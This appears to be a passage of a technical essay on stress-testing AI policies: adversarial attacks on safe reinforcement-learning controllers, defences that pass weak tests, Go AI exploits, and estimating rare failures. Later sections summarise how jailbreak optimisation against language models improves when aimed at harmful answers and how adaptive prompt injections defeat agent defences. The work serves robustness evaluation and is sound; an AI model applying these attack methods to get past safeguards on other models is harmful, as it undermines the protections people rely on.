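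This argument is weaker for trained policies, because they are not optimal. All six undefended policies had an average cost below 5 without an attack, so they had some slack. On Ant-Run, MR raised the reward of one policy that Liu and colleagues had trained to withstand it from 596 to 679, a 14% increase, but the policy remained safe, with a cost of only 1.56. MR also needs a task in which unsafe behaviour earns more reward. If a robot earned reward for keeping away from walls, maximising its reward would make it safer.

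### What a one-step critic leaves out

MC targets cost directly, so if it found the true maximum, no other attack could produce a higher cost. But on Ant-Run, MR reached a cost of 120.68 while MC reached only 65.56, so MC did not find the maximum there.

One reason is that the critic, Q_c(s, a), estimates the cost if the policy takes action a now and then runs undisturbed, but the attacker will keep falsifying readings. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) calls this assumption "pessimistic" because it treats the attacked policy as performing about as well as the original.

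Suppose the car from the earlier example travels at 8.5 metres per second, and a false reading can add at most 1 to its speed at each step. A single false reading can bring the car only to 9.5, which is under the limit, and the policy returns to 8.5 as soon as the readings are correct again. A perfectly accurate cost critic therefore gives 0 for every available action, so MC does not favour acceleration. Two false readings in a row would bring the car to 10.5, above the limit. MR finds this attack because going faster immediately earns more reward. The same may have happened on Ant-Run, which also has a speed limit, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

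They do say that the attacks depend heavily on how accurate the learned critics are. The Drone-Circle results are clear evidence of a problem with either the critics or the search. The undefended policies earned 707 there without an attack and 122 under MR, which is supposed to raise reward. An attacker may always show the true state, so the highest achievable reward is at least 707, and MR fell short of it by at least 585.

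Combining the two objectives can produce a stronger attack than MC alone. On Car-Circle, an attack that weighted cost three times as heavily as reward caused a cost of about 85, compared with 39 for MC alone and 89 for MR alone. Liu and colleagues found no weighting that was consistently best. MR was not always stronger than MC, either. Against policies trained with another method, CVPO, MC caused a cost of 98 on the same task and MR caused 52.

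One-step attacks on reward have the same weakness. In tests by Qiaoben and colleagues, a HalfCheetah agent earned a reward of 5,584 under a critic-based attack, slightly more than the 5,336 it earned under random noise. A trained adversary reduced its reward to −658. But on Atari games, the critic-based attack was often nearly as strong as the best one.

Qiaoben and colleagues also show that MAD-style attacks can fail for a reason unrelated to critics. In their grid world, the best and worst routes both turn right in the same cell. An attack that always tries to change the policy's action makes the policy less likely to turn right there, and so less likely to reach the worst outcome. The strongest attack would leave the action in that cell unchanged and interfere later.

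Their own method first trains a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible, then searches for false readings that make the victim behave like that policy. It outperformed the trained adversary on three of four robots, but on HalfCheetah it reduced the reward only to −315. The method relies on the opposite assumption, that the attacked victim will perform about as badly as the worst policy. This may not hold when the attacker can change the readings only slightly.

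### Defences that pass a weak test

Judging a defence by a weak attack gives developers false confidence. One common defence, which Liu and colleagues call SA-PPOL in their setting, penalises the policy during training for acting differently on true readings and on false ones generated by MAD. On Car-Run, the resulting policies had an average cost of 0.0 under adaptive MAD but 13.77 under MC, well over the limit of 5.

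The other tasks follow a similar pattern. SA-PPOL stayed within the limit on four of the six tasks under adaptive MAD, but exceeded it on all six under both MC and MR. On Car-Circle, its cost under MC was 126, higher than any tested attack caused for the undefended policies. The defence made the policies less sensitive to the attack used in training and testing, but a stronger attack did more damage than it had without the defence.

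Sun and colleagues found the same problem with reward. An Ant policy trained with the original version of this defence earned 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under MAD, so the attack seemed harmless. The policy earned −1,296 under PA-AD with the same budget.

Using a stronger attack in the same training penalty did not reliably help. When Liu and colleagues replaced MAD with MC or MR, some policies learned almost nothing. On Ant-Circle, both versions had a cost of 0 under every attack but earned a reward below 1, compared with 187 for the undefended policies. A robot that hardly moves never leaves the safe strip, so cost is meaningful only alongside reward.

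Adversarial training did better. It trains the policy under attack, so the policy learns from the consequences of false readings, but the policy can still fail against an attack not used in training. In Li and colleagues' tests, a Hopper policy trained this way earned a reward of 2,101 without an attack, 1,001 under the strongest attack and 3,156 under the critic-based one. Testing only the critic-based attack would have suggested that attacks improve the policy's performance.

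The ranking of defences can also change with the attacker's knowledge. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) studies attackers who have only recordings of a robot's safe runs and no access to the policy or its critics. Against these attackers, the penalty on changed actions reduced the cost, while adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. Liu and colleagues found the reverse with attackers who knew the policy.

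### The guarantee behind adversarial training

Liu and colleagues give a reason to trust policies trained against MC. They state that if a policy's cost under the MC attacker is within the limit, the policy is guaranteed to be safe under every attack with the same budget.

This is true if "the MC attacker" means the one that causes the highest possible cost, because if that attacker cannot push the policy over the limit, none can. However, the proof in the paper's appendix defines the attacker by the critic of the unattacked policy, and a later step assumes that this attacker also makes the best choice when the attack continues at every future step. The car at 8.5 metres per second shows why this doesn't follow. Even with an exact critic and a perfect optimiser, MC may leave the readings unchanged and cause no cost, although two false readings would make the car speed.

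The published results let us test the guarantee. The next table compares the average cost of policies trained against MC with that of the undefended policies.

| Task | Trained against MC, attacked with MC | Trained against MC, attacked with MR | Undefended, attacked with MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.00 | 0.02 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 3.00 | 13.48 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 2.21 | 5.30 | 120.68 |
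| Car-Circle | 1.44 | 8.99 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 11.16 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 1.90 | 9.00 | 80.59 |

The trained policies stay within the cost limit of 5 on all six tasks under MC, but exceed it on five under MR, which has the same budget. The excess on Ant-Run is small. On Drone-Run, the cost is over the limit even when discounted, as it is in the theorem, so that later violations weigh less. An episode there lasts only 100 steps, so with the discount factor of 0.995 used in training, a cost of 13.48 is still at least 8.2. Staying within the limit under MC was supposed to guarantee that the policies were safe, but they exceeded it under another permitted attack.

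These results are consistent with the theorem, which applies to an exact attacker, and show that the attack used in the experiments was not exact. Finding the exact attack on a neural-network policy means solving the worst-case problem that the surrogate was meant to avoid. If an approximate attack causes a cost of 3, the highest possible cost is at least 3, but guaranteeing a limit of 5 requires proof that no attack can exceed it.

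The training still greatly reduced the cost under MR on every task except Drone-Circle, where the cost fell by almost half. However, the policies earned between 10% and 56% less reward when not attacked. A developer could reasonably accept that loss based on the experiments, but not based on the guarantee.

### The same mismatch in classifiers and language models

Image classifiers have a simpler version of this problem because they make only one decision, with no future to estimate. An attacker wants the classifier to choose the wrong label. The usual surrogate for this yes-or-no outcome is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that maximising cross-entropy can select a harmless change over a successful attack.

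Take a classifier with ten labels and two possible changes to an image. Change A spreads the probability almost evenly, leaving the correct label just ahead. Change B makes the classifier choose a wrong label by a narrow margin.

| Change | Probability of correct label | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

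Cross-entropy is higher for A, although only B causes an error. The margin, which is the highest probability of a wrong label minus the probability of the correct one, is higher for B. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so its sign, like that of the safety reward, always indicates whether an attack succeeds.

Cross-entropy remains a sensible objective for the defender. Suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it far enough forces the error down too. An attacker who raises it has no similar guarantee, because the error can stay at zero while the bound rises. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker should maximise the margin while the defender minimises cross-entropy. Training is then no longer a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss on a single score. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, makes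 the same case.

In experiments by Robey and colleagues, a simple attack on the margin matched AutoAttack, a much more complicated standard test. They also prove that no attack exists if the highest margin within the budget is zero or less. This applies only to the true highest margin, so a search that may have missed it can't rule out an attack.

Many automated attacks on language models maximise the probability that the model begins its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement, which is easier to measure than harm. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) still describes this as the general objective for attacks of its type. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show a case in which the phrase had a probability above 60% but the rest of the answer was harmless. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks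 Against Large Language Models* (2025), the fixed-phrase objective tends to make models recite the target text word for word. When Geisler and colleagues optimised the attack for the harmfulness of the model's actual answers instead, the success rate against one defended model rose from 2% to 50%, so a developer who relied on the original objective would have greatly overestimated the defence.

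## What a search can and cannot show about safety

The last premise in the argument for a surrogate is that the attacks an optimiser finds are good enough. That depends on whether the tester wants to use them to refute a claim that a policy is safe, to train a defence, or to support a claim that the policy is safe.

### Refuting a safety claim

One successful attack refutes the claim that no shift within the budget makes the policy fail, regardless of how the tester found it or how many others the search missed.

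A directed search can find failures that random testing rarely finds. Xiong and colleagues ran a helicopter policy with 28 state variables from 40,000 random starts and report a failure rate of 0.00%, which after rounding means at most two failures. Their guided search made the same policy fail in 0.26% of 80,000 runs around a single trajectory, or about 200 times.

An attack found in a simulator disproves a claim about the simulated system, but someone still has to check whether the real machine fails from the same state. The attack also doesn't show how often the policy would fail in ordinary use.

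### Training a defence

A defence has to work on attacks that nobody has seen yet, but a detector trained on examples is reliable only for states that resemble them.

Suppose a search in the one-dimensional example found attacks only between 1.08 and 1.1, and its safe runs started between −1 and 1. A detector with its threshold halfway between the two groups flags every state above 1.04. It misses a shift to 1.035 at first, but the next state is 1.07, which it flags, and a strong enough motor can still recover from there. It never flags a shift to −1.05 or any other attack on the negative side, so it misses half of the attack set Adv.

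An attacker who knows about the detector can limit the search to states the detector passes, and will soon try the negative side. Researchers call this an adaptive attack because the attacker designs it against the defence. A fixed attack is one that existed before the defence.

Xiong and colleagues also warn of covariate shift, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data. A shield can increase this shift by steering the robot into states that the original policy would not have visited.

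The board game Go provides a detailed test of defences trained on known attacks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that reliably beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. The attacker otherwise plays weakly and loses to human amateurs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this attack:

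- KataGo's developer added hand-made positions from the attack to the program's practice games.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which they retrained the program against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the result.
- They trained a program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

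| Defence | Games lost to the original attacker | Games lost to a new attacker | New attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | Few | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Few | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | Not given |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the programs searched different numbers of positions per move. The program that lost 81% of its games searched 512. When it searched 4,096, it lost only 4% to the same attacker. The program that lost 42% searched 65,536.

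After nine rounds, the program could beat all eight of the earlier attackers it had trained against. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring that a human player would find subtle and no harder to handle. The program had evidently learned to resist particular versions of the trick but not the general idea. The researchers also found an unrelated attack on the program trained on the practice positions. This attack tricks the program into giving away two stones, and it won 91% of games.

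Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. A Go attacker chooses a move at every turn and has no perturbation budget, so there are far more possible attacks than small shifts to a robot's state. A defence for the robot may be easier to complete, but the Go results are a reason to test it with a newly trained attacker.

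Studies of language-model agents have found a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on a fixed benchmark had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites twelve defences against which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, but adds that nobody has shown the same for defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model.

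### When a search finds nothing

If n independent random trials produce no failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.0075% for 40,000 trials. ε-ProVe's sampling rule is based on the same reasoning.

A failure rate at the 0.0075% limit would still mean 75 failures in a million disturbances. The trials would also very likely miss a much smaller attack set. The attacks on the ten-copy system fill about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ of the allowed box, some 3,300 times less than the limit, so 40,000 random shifts have a 99.9% chance of missing them all. Lowering the limit to the size of this attack set would take about 133 million trials without a failure.

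A directed search that finds nothing doesn't give even this limit, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones, so the runs are not random draws from the conditions the policy will face. In the system of Lidén Eddeland and colleagues described earlier, the score leads a search away from the failures. With a threshold of 0.95 on both inputs, the system fails for 0.25% of input pairs, so 40,000 random trials would produce about 100 failures. A search that follows the falling score could make 40,000 runs near the opposite corner and find none. The 3/n rule would then give a limit of 0.0075%, about 1/33 of the true rate.

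Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign provides if it exposes no bugs. One approach is to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new from how often recent inputs have done so. *STADS* (2018) found this estimate a useful indicator of the remaining risk, but biased because the fuzzer keeps changing how it picks inputs. The bias was largest in the first 12 hours and shrank as discoveries became rarer. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later research showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs.

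A tester can also plant known faults and count how many the search finds. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) recommends this for fuzzing and argues that small planted faults are representative of real bugs. If a search finds 90 of 100 planted attacks, its failure to find any others is meaningful evidence, provided the planted attacks are about as hard to find as natural ones.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, planted hard-to-find attacks in image classifiers. They picked random points within the budget and trained the classifiers to give the wrong answer at those points and the right one everywhere else. They had the wrong answer win by only a small margin, because confident errors made the attacks easier to find. They then discarded every planted attack that a stronger search could find, which left 206 attacks in 26 networks. The hidden-attack problems in the competition that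 Ladner and colleagues describe come from a newer version of this benchmark.

These networks prove that a strong search can fail when an attack exists, but they don't show how often that happens in networks nobody has tampered with. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) provides evidence on this. Its exact verifier found more attacks than a strong gradient-based search across all the training methods and network designs tested. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the verifier found an attack on 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none.

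### If the tester can't find an attack, can an attacker?

A developer can reasonably argue that an attack too well hidden for a competent tester is also too well hidden for an attacker with the same methods, information and computing resources. Tseng and colleagues use the amount of computing needed to train a winning attacker as one of their measures of robustness, and all three of their defences increased that amount.

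However, attackers often have advantages that the tester lacked. A tester works to a deadline, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the policy is in use. They can also start from attacks that testers have published. The attacker that beat KataGo in 92% of games despite its practice positions was a retrained version of the one those positions were meant to stop. Attackers may also have better information. For example, someone who steals the policy's weights can use gradients or an exact verifier. Tjeng and colleagues note that researchers have often broken defences that seemed successful when published.

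The defender also has to deal with every attack, while the attacker needs only one. Suppose the attacks lie in 100 separate regions, and each successful search finds an attack in one of them at random. The defender would need about 519 successful searches on average to find an attack in every region, and would still have only one example from some of them.

Failures can also happen without an attacker, because enough random gusts of wind will eventually include one that causes a bad shift. A tester with 40,000 runs would almost certainly find no failures in the ten-copy policy. But if 10,000 machines ran that policy and each met 100 random shifts a day, one of them would fail about every 44 days.

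In the extreme case, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that there are models whose failures exist but cannot be found by any efficient search.

### Estimating the probability of failure

A tester can estimate how often the policy fails under a stated distribution of disturbances instead of searching for attacks. Plain random sampling gives an unbiased estimate but needs many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. It takes roughly 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

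Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing more of them from dangerous regions. The tester samples from a proposal distribution q instead of the real distribution p, then corrects for this by weighting each failure at x by p(x)/q(x).

In the ten-copy system, each copy normally starts between 0.7 and 1.1. If the tester draws only from the top quarter of this range, 1.0 to 1.1, about 2.4% of runs fail. Each combination of starting values in that quarter is now 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely as before, so each failure counts as only 1/4¹⁰. This gives the correct failure rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 runs the typical error is about 6%, and plain sampling would need almost 11 billion runs to match it.

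A directed search can support a claim about the failure rate only if it can reach every region where failures occur and the tester knows how likely it was to pick each start. Bayesian optimisation, as Xiong and colleagues use it, doesn't supply those probabilities.

The tester in the ten-copy example already knew where the failures were. If the proposal leaves out a region that contains failures, the estimate will be too low, possibly without any sign of the error. Suppose the one-dimensional system starts equally often at 0.9 and −0.9, so that 17.2% of random shifts fail overall. A proposal that covers only positive states will count half the failures and give 8.6%, and more runs will make the tester more confident in that wrong number.

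The usual way to find a proposal is the cross-entropy method, which draws samples, shifts the proposal towards the failures among them and repeats. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses it to measure very low error rates in language models. The method can concentrate on the failures it finds first. In a two-dimensional test with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that one version missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. A proposal with heavier tails, which places more samples far from its centre, did better.

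Testers can also draw a share of the samples from the original distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate. But these samples will miss a tiny region just as ordinary testing does.

Another method, multilevel splitting, uses a score such as the safety reward to reach the failures in stages:

1. Run the policy from many random starts and keep the half with the lowest scores.
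2. Replace the discarded starts with copies of the survivors. Move each copy at random several times, rejecting any move that raises its score above the cut-off.
3. Repeat until the cut-off reaches 0, the edge of the attack set.

Each round halves the share of starts that remain, so the ten-copy system takes about 25 rounds. With 1,000 starts and ten moves per copy, this takes roughly 126,000 runs, whereas plain sampling needs an average of 44 million to find a single failure. The method relies on the score leading towards every failure region. If low scores lead to one region and a second is isolated, the survivors may all end up in the first.

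*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples from a control system. It also notes that falsification usually covers only a limited part of the failure space.

### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the same problem in small language models with one to four layers. Wu and Hilton feed a model random text from a specified distribution and estimate how often its top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular rare token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured over about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

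Importance sampling gave the best results, but it has to find inputs that produce the rare token. Wu and Hilton point out that this makes it at least as hard as searching for attacks. Their alternative estimates the probability from the model's internal activations. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes the two parts vary independently.

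In principle, it can be possible to estimate the probability of an output even when searching for an input that produces it is infeasible. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested these methods again alongside a form of multilevel splitting that works on activations. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors were larger for some tokens. A cautious auditor might prefer the method that overestimates, because an underestimate could hide a danger.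 Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not a formal safety certification, and nobody has tested it on models of modern size.

Large models can produce rare failures even when the input stays the same, because they choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but sampling 10,000 answers to each request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. A test with one answer per request would have missed nearly all of these requests.

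Angell and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then weighting the results to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can also fail if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures the original can produce.

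*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the probabilities of bad outputs in a small test to the worst cases among many more queries. It successfully forecast how often queries would exceed a risk level that no test query had reached. Like a safety score, these probabilities show how close each harmless case came to failure. The forecast relies on the most extreme cases continuing the pattern of the milder ones, so it could miss a failure with a separate cause.

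*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that approximates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. Its advantage over random sampling grows as the event becomes rarer, but so far the method covers wide networks with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. A trained policy acting in a physical environment is a much harder case.

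Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the distribution the tester chose, and an attacker can choose a different one.
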